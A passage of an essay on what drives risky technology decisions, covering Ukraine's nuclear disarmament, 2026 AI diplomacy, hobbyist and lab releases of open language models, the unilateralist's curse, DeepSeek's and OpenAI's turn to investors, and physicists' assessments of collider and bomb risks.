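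Giving up nuclear weapons can also raise a country's standing. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine had more than 4,000 of them on its territory. Public support for keeping them rose from 18% in May 1992 to as much as 45% in the summer of 1993, but parliament voted overwhelmingly in 1994 to give them up, and the last left the country by June 1996. Sagan argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had changed how having the bomb affected a country's reputation. A new nuclear power in the 1960s was grouped with France and China, but one in the 1990s would have been grouped with Iraq and North Korea. Many Ukrainian officials said that renouncing the weapons was the best way to raise the country's standing.

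Prestige was only one reason Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons. The United States and its allies also threatened it with economic harm if it refused, and they helped pay to dismantle the weapons. Sagan thinks the treaty made the money easier to accept, because Ukrainians could see it as help in keeping a promise rather than as a foreign power buying their arsenal. Any leader considering such a bargain today will remember that Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022.

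Sagan also proposed offering Japan, Germany and India permanent seats on the UN Security Council on condition that they stayed non-nuclear. Nobody made the offer, and India tested more weapons in 1998, so we don't know whether the idea would have worked. It would be hard to copy for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could make the bomb a source of shame rather than pride partly because inspectors could tell who was building one, whereas countries still take pride in having a powerful AI model.

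### What governments agreed in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about limits but have published very little. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese government said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

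The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included it. The two leaders therefore appear to have agreed on a principle in conversation, but there is no public text that either could accuse the other of breaking. An incident channel could still be useful, because if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that what each side imagines about the other intensifies the race, better information would remove one reason for racing.

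Britain is trying to earn standing by bringing other countries together. The prime minister was presenting the country as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans should always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). During the exchange, he read from a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up the work (reproduced in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

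Burnham wants an agreement called the Manchester Compact. It would cover people's ability to intervene, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The compact is still a proposal, and no other country has signed it. Britain will host the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). Burnham's government plans to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

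Britain has less to lose from limits on AI than the countries it hopes to persuade. Its best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, so Britain has no national champion to hold back. A successful agreement would bring Burnham admiration that Britain could not win by building the best model. Trump and Xi would have to share that admiration with their host while accepting most of the limits, so they may prefer an agreement they can take credit for.

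## Why hobbyists and research groups release powerful models

Anyone can download Falcon and Apertus, the national models from Abu Dhabi and Switzerland, for free, as they can many models from companies, universities and volunteer groups. The developers give away something expensive and lose control of it. Profit explains some of these releases, but many of the people behind them had little prospect of earning anything directly.

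### Recognition, passion and neglected languages

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language model projects, ranging from Meta's Llama to volunteer groups. The developers gave social, economic and technical reasons for their work. Some wanted AI to work in languages that large companies neglect. A team at SCB 10X, the innovation arm of a Thai bank, wanted a model that could handle both Thai language and Thai culture. Masakhane, a grassroots network for African languages, built its own dataset because African universities would not pay for the existing ones. Several teams wanted to build open versions of famous closed models so that other researchers could study and repeat the work.

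Many also wanted recognition. An organiser of BigScience, a large volunteer project, said that laboratories release models partly "to shape the narrative" about who is best. A member of the Thai team said that with a purely internal model, "no one will know how good your model is". Others described enthusiasm. A developer at the Chinese company Ant Group guessed that half of China's open-source AI community were PhD students who worked 16 hours a day and slept for the rest.

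These interviews show which motives exist, but not how common or strong each one is. Linåker and colleagues also chose established projects and left out hobby-level ones, so they probably missed the people with the least commercial reason to release a model.

In *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, Lakhani and Wolf (2005) asked 684 open-source programmers, who publish code for anyone to use and change, to choose up to three reasons for contributing. About 45% chose intellectual stimulation and 41% chose improving their skills, while only 11% chose their reputation among other open-source programmers. This suggests that curiosity motivated them more than prestige, although people may be reluctant to admit that they want to be admired. About 40% were paid for the work, so not all of them were volunteers.

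Recognition can also turn into money, so P (prestige) in the rule for going ahead can become M (money) a year or two later. Linåker and colleagues report that open work lets developers show their skills to employers and helps academics collect the citations they need for promotion. A free release is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't care about money. Companies have commercial reasons too, and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta opened Llama because more users would help make it better.

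### Two copies of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a small version but held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, set out to build his own copy of GPT-2, though he had never worked with this kind of model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimates that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it, using chips that Google lent him. On 6 June he announced that he would release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He argued that a release could help people learn to deal with misinformation.

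A week later he decided against it. The public discussion that followed his announcement persuaded him, though a conversation with OpenAI had not. By then he also knew that his copy was poor. In an *Addendum* he reports that GPT-2 scored 18.67 on a standard text-prediction test, where lower is better, and his model scored 43.79. He thought he could easily fix the fault and was "very tempted" to try, but held back. He called the decision mostly symbolic, a way to establish a habit of cooperation before somebody built something more dangerous.

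Leahy's case shows that argument can influence a hobbyist whom a fine would hardly have affected, since he had no funding beyond his parents' support. But he gave up little by not releasing the model. He had already satisfied his curiosity by building it, and his restraint probably earned him more admiration than releasing a weak copy of GPT-2 would have.

In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a working copy of OpenAI's GPT-2. They had no experience with language models and used chips that Google provided, worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, argues that OpenAI's delay in releasing the model could protect people only if it was hard to copy, and that two students had shown it was not. They also thought researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text. They published the weights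 without any control over who used them.

OpenAI itself released the full GPT-2 in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported minimal evidence of misuse. OpenAI had watched public forums, where a few people discussed spam and phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing passwords) but did not seem to be building tools for it. It acknowledged that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. By 2024, as Willison noted, anyone could train a model comparable to GPT-2 for about $20.

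### EleutherAI's copy of GPT-3

After OpenAI built GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, Leahy suggested in an online chat that it would be fun to copy that too. Another member, Leo Gao, replied "this but unironically". In July 2020 they and Sid Black founded EleutherAI, which was at first a chat server that anyone could join. In *Episode 3* of the Open Source Initiative's podcast, Leahy called it "a fun hobby project" by bored hackers during the pandemic.

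In EleutherAI's (2021) recollections of its first year, one member wrote of people who had become convinced that they "could actually make history". Another had resented not getting access to GPT-3, and later found his first stable job partly through friends he made in the group. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) emphasise public access and the wish to study the dangers of powerful models in the open.

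The group did not always act as if it wanted prestige. It left its first two GPT-Neo models on its hard drives for months before releasing them in March 2021, because members saw them as practice. It also worked in public, knowing that better-funded teams could take its ideas and publish first. Phang and colleagues call this "an acceptable sacrifice", although members sometimes cited their own tweets to prove they had been first.

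Enthusiasm was not enough to finish the job, because volunteers drifted away or delivered work late and nobody could afford the computing. Google again lent chips. The cloud company CoreWeave then offered more on condition that EleutherAI thanked it prominently, made a smaller version that would be easier to run, and published the weights. CoreWeave wanted help testing its hardware and liked the idea of breaking what the group called Microsoft's monopoly. Even with this help, EleutherAI's largest model, released in 2022, had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

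In a post explaining why it released models, EleutherAI argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed that building a bigger model worked. EleutherAI reasoned that if volunteers could copy GPT-3 with donated computing, well-funded enemies certainly could. It did set a limit, though a generous one. It said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what it might do.

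The argument is convincing about governments, which can hire engineers and buy chips, but less so about people who can do neither. Leahy himself thought that only a few dozen people in the world really knew how to train such models when EleutherAI began, but releasing a model lets everyone else download it already trained.

Some people did misuse GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter EleutherAI model. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher retrained it on posts from an abusive section of the forum 4chan, then let it post thousands of messages there. In 2023 the security company SlashNext reported that criminals were selling WormGPT, a tool for writing fraudulent emails that was apparently a version of GPT-J. These harms were real, but much smaller than the catastrophes people fear from frontier AI.

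EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in 2023. It now has 15 staff and counts more than 100 million downloads of its models. Part of its work is on safeguards that would still work after users retrain an open-weight model. Such safeguards would remove one of the main objections to releasing these models. Leahy went on to found Conjecture, an AI safety company. *Connor Leahy*, an online biography, describes him as US director of ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent superintelligent AI from causing human extinction.

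### OpenClaw spreads in weeks

Peter Steinberger built the AI agent OpenClaw largely for fun rather than money. He did not have to train a model, because OpenClaw runs on other people's. He first published it in November 2025 under another name, and by January 2026 it was drawing an estimated 2.3 million downloads a month, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenClaw creator announces move to OpenAI* (2026).

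OpenClaw's early safeguards were weak for a program that could read its users' messages and run commands on their computers. Security researchers at Cisco tested a third-party add-on for it and found that the add-on secretly sent data to an outside server. They showed that the danger was real, but not how many people had been harmed. Most of the risk fell on people who chose to install the agent, though anyone whose messages it could read was also exposed. Companies that sell access to models could still cut off abusive customers.

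华尔街见闻's *OpenClaw之父：一夜爆红，差点毁了我*, a Chinese news report, recounts that Steinberger had only wanted to make something cool, and that the harassment that came with sudden fame almost led him to delete the project. Copies would still have remained on other people's computers.

Other people saw a business in OpenClaw. Willison quotes Kris Marszalek, who had bought ai.com for $70 million and was advertising a supposedly safer version of OpenClaw. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February instead of building a company around the project. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's promise that a foundation would keep the project open with OpenAI's support. *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that version 2.0, released in August, changed the project's security along with much else. Millions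 of people had already downloaded OpenClaw before this more careful work.

### The least cautious actor decides

Leahy held back, but two other students put a copy of GPT-2 on the internet. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When many actors can each take a step alone, the least cautious one tends to decide for everyone.

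The unilateralist's curse can arise even when no one is selfish. Suppose a release would do more harm than good, and several developers each honestly estimate its value. Some will guess too high and some too low. If just one developer overestimates the value enough to think the release worthwhile, the model will be released, even if all the others correctly decide against it.

Let p be the chance that any one actor releases the model, and n the number of actors. Each holds back with probability 1 − p. If they decide independently, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that somebody releases it is

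1 − (1 − p)^n

If each actor independently has a 2% chance of releasing a model, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with five actors and 64% with 50. To keep the overall chance at 2% with 50 actors, each actor's chance would have to fall to about 0.04%. Falling costs increase the risk by adding actors. The computing needed to train a copy of GPT-2 cost $50,000 in 2019, which few students could afford, but $20 in 2024, which almost anyone could pay.

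In practice, developers read the same papers and talk to the same people, so they tend to make the same mistakes. This makes the chance of release lower than the formula's figure. If all 50 developers always reached the same conclusion, the chance would be 2%.

Sharing information works better because independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose five developers pool their estimates and all act on the average. The average is typically off by less than half as much as a single estimate (the error shrinks by a factor of the square root of five). If the errors follow a bell curve, a 2% chance of a mistaken release then falls to about two in a million. Real discussions never work that well, but Leahy's announcement had a roughly similar effect. By stating his plan three weeks before acting on it, he gave people who disagreed a chance to tell him why.

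Talking to each other does much less to prevent harmful releases if developers want different things. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider people trying to serve the common good. But a developer who wants to be famous for the largest open model may release it even after accepting that it will do some harm, because the developer gets the fame while other people suffer the harm. Prestige therefore makes release more likely, and better information cannot fully correct this.

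The same arithmetic applies when a good release needs unanimous agreement. Suppose a model would do more good than harm, but 50 people must all agree before anyone publishes it, and each has an independent 2% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one of them stops it is 64%. Developers can also be too deferential. If each holds back because nobody else has released such a model, they may all be mistaking one another's silence for a considered judgement, when the others lacked the chips or the time.

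Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that a group could take a majority vote, which protects against both wrongly releasing a model and wrongly withholding it. With five voters who are each wrong 2% of the time, the majority is wrong about once in 13,000 decisions, if their errors are independent. But a wrong release is harder to correct, because the group can release a withheld model next year but can't take back a released one. That is a reason to require more than a bare majority for the most dangerous models, though not to give everyone a veto. With GPT-2, the people who released early seem to have been right about the danger, and another year of waiting would have delayed research for little gain.

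### What volunteers cannot build

Few groups can build frontier models so far. Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, some 2,000 times the price of the Brown students' computing. Even BigScience, which brought together more than 1,000 volunteers to build the model BLOOM, needed a French public supercomputer. According to Linåker and colleagues, it also relied on 12 to 45 full-time employees of Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing open models.

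Most hobbyists therefore adapt what companies and institutes release. A Meta employee told Linåker and colleagues that people had uploaded about 60,000 modified versions of Llama. Adapting a model costs far less than training one, and it can teach a model Polish or strip out its safeguards. The decision to release the original model matters most, and at most a few dozen organisations can make it for a model near the frontier. Many of these are companies with customers and investors, so they have commercial as well as reputational reasons to release models.

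Those releases follow the frontier closely. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The gap to the true frontier is larger than Raschka's figures because the leading laboratories have stronger models they have not released. Still, when a company puts safeguards on a new public model to stop people misusing some ability, it may be only a few months before those people can download a model with a similar ability and no enforceable safeguards.

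### What openness is good for

Supporters of open models mainly argue that openness lets outsiders check and improve the technology. Linåker and colleagues give an example from Ai2, an American non-profit institute that publishes its training data as well as its weights. Outside researchers found that certain rare strings of text made models fail in strange but repeatable ways, and traced some of the failures to strings that hardly appeared in the training data. Public data make that explanation much easier to test. Ai2 then used the finding to make its own training more stable.

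Open models also serve people whom companies would otherwise leave out. The Thai and Polish teams could adapt existing models far more cheaply than they could train new ones. A licence that requires the model maker's approval can take this benefit away, as it did for the Ant Group developer, who could not apply to use Llama because he was in mainland China.

Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told the US Senate that the group's founders thought keeping GPT-3 closed had hindered research into its limitations and biases. Leahy made a similar argument but did not think it applied to every model. He told the Open Source Initiative that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that he hoped its makers would be able to hold it back.

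A delayed release would still provide most of these benefits. A linguist adapting a model to Thai, or a researcher studying why models fail, can do useful work with one that is six months old. Someone defending a computer network may not be able to wait if attackers already have something better. The delay would hurt the developer's prestige most. Linåker and colleagues cite research showing that users flock to a new open model and soon leave it for a newer one, so a laboratory that waited six months would probably get very little recognition for its release.

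## What happens when a research-first laboratory needs capital

The volunteers who copied GPT-3 still had plenty of ideas when they ran short of computing power. A frontier laboratory has the same problem but needs billions of dollars to solve it, and few people will donate that much to satisfy someone else's curiosity. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023, and OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, both set out to put research ahead of profit but later turned to investors.

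### Liang's reasons

Liang made his money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades with computer models. By 2021 it had put about 1 billion yuan into a cluster of some 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, although Liang said trading alone would have needed only a few. When 于 (2023) asked him in *The Madness of High-Flyer* why it had bought so many, he said the main reason was curiosity about what AI could do. He compared the chips to a piano, which a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play it. He could offer no commercial reason for this kind of research, "because it's not profitable".

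Liang said he had talked to venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies to sell later, and found that they wanted products sooner than he did. High-Flyer's research budget paid for the work instead.

ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates a second interview, from July 2024, in which Liang gave two more reasons. He said that releasing models openly "earns us respect" and that engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work. He also wanted China to contribute original ideas after decades of copying other people's. His account therefore includes curiosity, prestige and national pride. He had no short-term plans to raise funds. "Money has never been the problem for us", he said, and he blamed the American ban on shipments of advanced chips for holding DeepSeek back.

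Liang had a reason to talk this way, because he was also recruiting and said he wanted people with passion. The chips are better evidence of his motives, because High-Flyer bought them before ChatGPT made AI fashionable, when, by his account, most people could not understand the purchase. But he could afford them because the fund was doing well, so the interviews could not show what he would do when the work cost more than High-Flyer could pay.

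### From no investors to a queue

DeepSeek began its first outside fundraising in April 2026 and closed it in June. It raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, at a valuation above $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*.

The cost of computing explains much of the reversal. 黄 (2026), in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, cites figures from The Information, a technology news site. DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on chips, rented servers and other AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, compared with about 1.2 billion in the whole of 2025. Its revenue over those seven months was about 475 million yuan and its net loss 715 million. (The loss is much smaller than the spending, probably because accountants spread the cost of equipment over several years.)

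Liang put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the round, which would have paid for about 13 months of infrastructure at the 2026 rate of spending. By July the Bloomberg Billionaires Index valued his fortune at $36 billion, more than that of any other founder of an AI model company. His fortune had more than doubled because investors had put a higher price on DeepSeek, but he could not spend that gain on chips without selling shares.

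DeepSeek also needed money to keep its staff, who may care about it a great deal even if the founder cares little. ByteDance, Xiaomi and other rivals had hired away some of its researchers, according to 金融界's *新股消息* (2026).

### A leaked conversation with investors

In July a purported transcript of Liang's four-hour meeting with investors began to circulate online. Liang has not confirmed it, and Bloomberg could not verify it. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian business, published translated extracts. In them, an investor asks the speaker how he will balance research against the capital markets, and he answers that "we want it all". He says that, unlike AT&T's research laboratory Bell Labs, DeepSeek has to earn its own living, and that it could do so by selling access to its models if technical progress stopped.

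The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, published a Reuters summary of a Chinese report on the transcript. In that account, Liang put building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) ahead of maximising profit. He again called computing power the biggest constraint.

If the transcript is genuine, it is better evidence of Liang's motives than the interviews are, because a founder talking to investors would normally exaggerate his interest in profit, and Liang played his down. But so many people wanted to invest that this probably didn't hurt his fundraising. Someone who cared only about research would also have had no reason to make a fallback plan for how DeepSeek could survive if the research stopped succeeding.

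Extra money has not ended DeepSeek's shortage of chips, so Liang's 2024 remark may still be partly true. American restrictions prevent the company from buying some of the best chips at any price. It can still rent more servers, buy Chinese chips and build its own data centres, all of which are expensive.

### Terms that protect Liang

Most of the first-round investors could not buy shares in DeepSeek directly, so they put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, which invested it in the company. They have no votes and cannot sell for five years. No outsider supplied more than a fifth of the round. The largest contributor after Liang was the internet company Tencent, with about 10 billion yuan, according to 金融界's *消息称DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026).

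Unlike the other investors, China's state-backed AI investment fund invested directly and can vote, but it put in only about 980 million yuan, or 2% of the round. 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that Liang still owned about 78% of the company afterwards, so the fund could not outvote him. A government that wanted to influence DeepSeek would have stronger means than this vote, such as refusing to let it list its shares.

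The lack of votes protects the research most directly, because investors cannot replace Liang or order him to stop publishing models. Until 2031, the five-year lock-up also prevents them from threatening to sell. Many of them manage other people's money and will eventually have to return it, so they will want a way to sell their stakes by then.

All these terms protect Liang's control rather than the research. The reported terms don't oblige DeepSeek to keep its models open or to put AGI first. Liang has promised investors to do both, but if he changed his mind, the people best placed to object would be shareholders without votes.

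The terms have also been hard to enforce. 黄 reports that some investors let others in through layers of holding companies, and that Liang began personally checking who the final owners were.

### The second round and the share listing

Liang went back to investors within weeks. In late July DeepSeek told some of them that it was suspending a second round, partly because the leak had annoyed him, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). But the talks had resumed by 5 August, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026). The target then doubled to 100 billion yuan, mainly to pay for computing power, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026).

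Company records show that the new investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a single partnership, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (20 November), which puts the company's value at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). DeepSeek has not disclosed how much it raised, but earlier reports put it at about 105.5 billion yuan, which fits the size of the stake. If Liang bought none of the new shares, he now owns about 65% of the company, worth nearly $60 billion on paper.

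His wealth and the 20 billion yuan he invested are both weak evidence about whether he wants money. He could keep control only by keeping his shares, which became valuable, and the 20 billion yuan was also an excellent investment. Second-round investors paid at least a quarter more than the June price.

The new shareholders include the state-owned telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, as well as makers of phones, cars and household appliances. Yicai Global does not report what voting rights they have. Some could become important customers or suppliers, which would make them awkward for DeepSeek to ignore even if they had no votes.

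A public listing would create a more lasting dependence. DeepSeek has hired the bank CITIC Securities to prepare one on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). In June the Shanghai exchange had made listing easier for AI companies with little revenue. 字母榜 reports that DeepSeek planned to apply around the end of 2026 and list in 2027. Applicants need at least one model in large-scale use and must publish figures on users and downloads. A company can meet those conditions and still do basic research, but it would have a strong reason to please users as well as other scientists.

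DeepSeek already shows signs of changing. In 2024 Liang saw no need for it to build applications. By September 2026 it had about 300 employees and was hiring 150 more for a team whose jobs include building systems to run AI agents. In the transcript, though, the speaker says that new models should first speed up DeepSeek's own research, so the same agents could serve both the investors and the research.

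### How OpenAI left its nonprofit structure behind

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which gave its mission stronger legal protection than DeepSeek's has ever had. It had no shareholders to demand a return, but this also meant it had little to offer anyone with billions to invest. Elon Musk, a co-founder, gave $38 million in its first years, a generous donation but far too little to train frontier models.

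In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's board and owns roughly a quarter of it.

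Investors had helped bring about this change. The Japanese company SoftBank led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI in 2025 and could halve the total if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of the year. Because OpenAI needed the money, SoftBank could influence how it was organised without holding a majority of the votes.

### What the founders wrote and said

Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had enriched themselves by turning the nonprofit into a business. The lawsuit made parts of Brockman's diary public. Fortune (2026) quotes an entry from September 2017, when the founders were arguing with Musk about who would control OpenAI. Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

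That November, Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that if they became a company three months later, "it was a lie". Days later he added that "it would be nice to be making the billions", though he could not see how to do it without a nasty fight.

Brockman's diary is some of the best evidence that money attracted a founder of a frontier laboratory, because people have less reason to flatter themselves in a diary than in an interview. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited it in January 2026 when she refused to decide the case without a trial, according to Local News Matters. By the trial that spring, Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk's lawyer repeatedly asked Brockman why he had not given the nonprofit the $29 billion beyond his original goal. The judge remarked that Brockman "hasn't really answered the question", according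 to the Miami Herald.

But Brockman's diary does not show that he wanted only money. He complained that Musk's side had picked out the worst passages, and even those mention his freedom to choose as well as his finances. In Sherwood News' account of his testimony, OpenAI had reached "a fork in the road" and could either give Musk total control or raise capital as a business. Someone who cared only about the mission might also have preferred investors to Musk. *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot* reports that Brockman told the court that the founders had been consistent about the mission and that the foundation's stake was worth $150 billion.

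Musk's motives were also in dispute. He had co-founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and OpenAI said he was suing to weaken a rival, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

OpenAI won Musk's lawsuit on 18 May 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. According to Fortune (2026), Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. The jurors never considered whether the founders had betrayed the nonprofit, so the verdict does not settle whether Musk was right about their motives. OpenAI was by then worth $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public.

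### The value of one more dollar

In the rule for going ahead, a fine has no effect on someone whose weight on money, a, is zero. That is true only if money buys nothing else they want. Let v be the prestige and satisfied curiosity that a laboratory would gain from one more dollar in its budget. A founder who wants no money personally, but whose laboratory receives the gains and pays the fines, goes ahead when

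vM + P + K > q(vF + L)

The fine, F, matters again, because every dollar the laboratory pays is a dollar it cannot spend on computing. M matters again too, so the founder will also do things for money, such as selling a product they find dull. When Liang said in 2024 that money had never been the problem, he was in effect saying that v was close to zero. By 2026 DeepSeek was raising money as fast as it could, so v must have risen a great deal, even if Liang cared no more about being rich than before.

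If investors replace a share s of whatever the laboratory pays, the term for the fine shrinks from qvF to qv(1 − s)F. A laboratory with many investors eager to fund it has an s close to 1, so a fine would barely slow it down.

Fines based on revenue have very little effect on a laboratory that relies on investors' money. DeepSeek spent about 52 million yuan a day on infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, so a fine of 1 billion yuan would have equaled 19 days of that spending. A fine of 3% of a year's revenue, assuming sales continued at the same rate, would have equaled about half a day.

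A lender can demand repayment on a fixed date and may be able to seize chips that the laboratory pledged as security, whereas an investor without votes can only wait. A founder who wants to protect research from interference should therefore prefer investors like Liang's to a bank, at least while investors accept such terms.

### Founders who use investors

Another possible view is that the investors are the ones who have lost control. They supplied about 31 billion yuan in DeepSeek's first funding round, but they have no votes, cannot sell for five years and were warned that profit was not the priority. 金融界's *就等梁文锋敲钟了* (2026) reports that one fund's partner recalled being offered a place in the round if the fund could prove within a day that it had 2 billion yuan. It could not do so in time. On this view, Liang is using the investors' money for his own research.

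Brockman's diary also partly supports this view. OpenAI's founders turned to investors to escape Musk, who was offering money on condition that he took charge. A founder with several sources of capital can have more freedom than one who relies on a single generous patron.

So far this describes DeepSeek better. Its investors have not visibly changed what it researches, and Liang could outvote them all. But his freedom depends on their enthusiasm, and he has already needed them twice in a year. If the next model disappoints or AI shares fall, new investors can ask for votes, a faster route to profit or an end to open releases. Liang could refuse, but then he would have to do less research. OpenAI removed its caps on profit after six years, partly because it needed capital, and DeepSeek's terms are only a few months old.

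Investors who gain influence will not necessarily use it to make a laboratory more careful. They have good reason to fear a large fine or a scandal before a share sale, but also to want the next model released sooner.

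## Particle colliders: physicists judging the risks of their own experiments

AI laboratories have investors, which makes it hard to tell how curiosity alone affects their judgement of risk. Governments fund particle colliders to find out how nature works, and nobody expects to profit from the answer. Even so, physicists have several times had to ask whether an experiment could destroy the world, and the people who answered usually wanted the experiment to go ahead.

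### Igniting the atmosphere

Many physicists at Los Alamos badly wanted to know whether the bomb would work, but some also worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. Each fusion would release more heat, which might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and a colleague concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen to sustain such a reaction. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent finds their argument convincing in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). But the three physicists admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

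They did not estimate the chance of disaster. Yet Arthur Compton, who helped to run the bomb project, apparently told the novelist Pearl Buck that he had set a limit. In a magazine interview published in 1959, she reported that he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading theorist at Los Alamos, about this in 2000. Bethe thought Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large", because the conditions for ignition could not plausibly arise.

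Bethe was probably right about the physics, but Compton's limit is still alarming. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Some people might accept that to win a war, but the project was secret, so nobody outside it had a say.

### Strange matter, black holes and vacuum decay

A collider accelerates particles to almost the speed of light and smashes them together so that physicists can study what comes out. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson traces the public alarm to a letter in the July 1999 *Scientific American*, in which a reader named Walter Wagner asked whether RHIC could make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not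 but that it might produce something else, called a strangelet, though he thought a disaster was not plausible. Brookhaven's director soon asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the danger.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three possible accidents in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The one they examined most closely involved strange matter. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down, while strange matter would also contain a third, the strange quark. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could attract ordinary nuclei, which are positive, and turn them into more strange matter. The strangelet would grow until the whole Earth had become a very dense ball about 100 metres across.

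A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that nothing can escape. If a tiny one formed in a collider, stayed inside the Earth and kept absorbing matter, it could eventually swallow the planet. Vacuum decay would be worse. Physicists think empty space has energy, and it may not be in its lowest possible energy state. A violent enough collision might push a small bubble of space into a lower-energy state. The bubble would then expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, including other stars.

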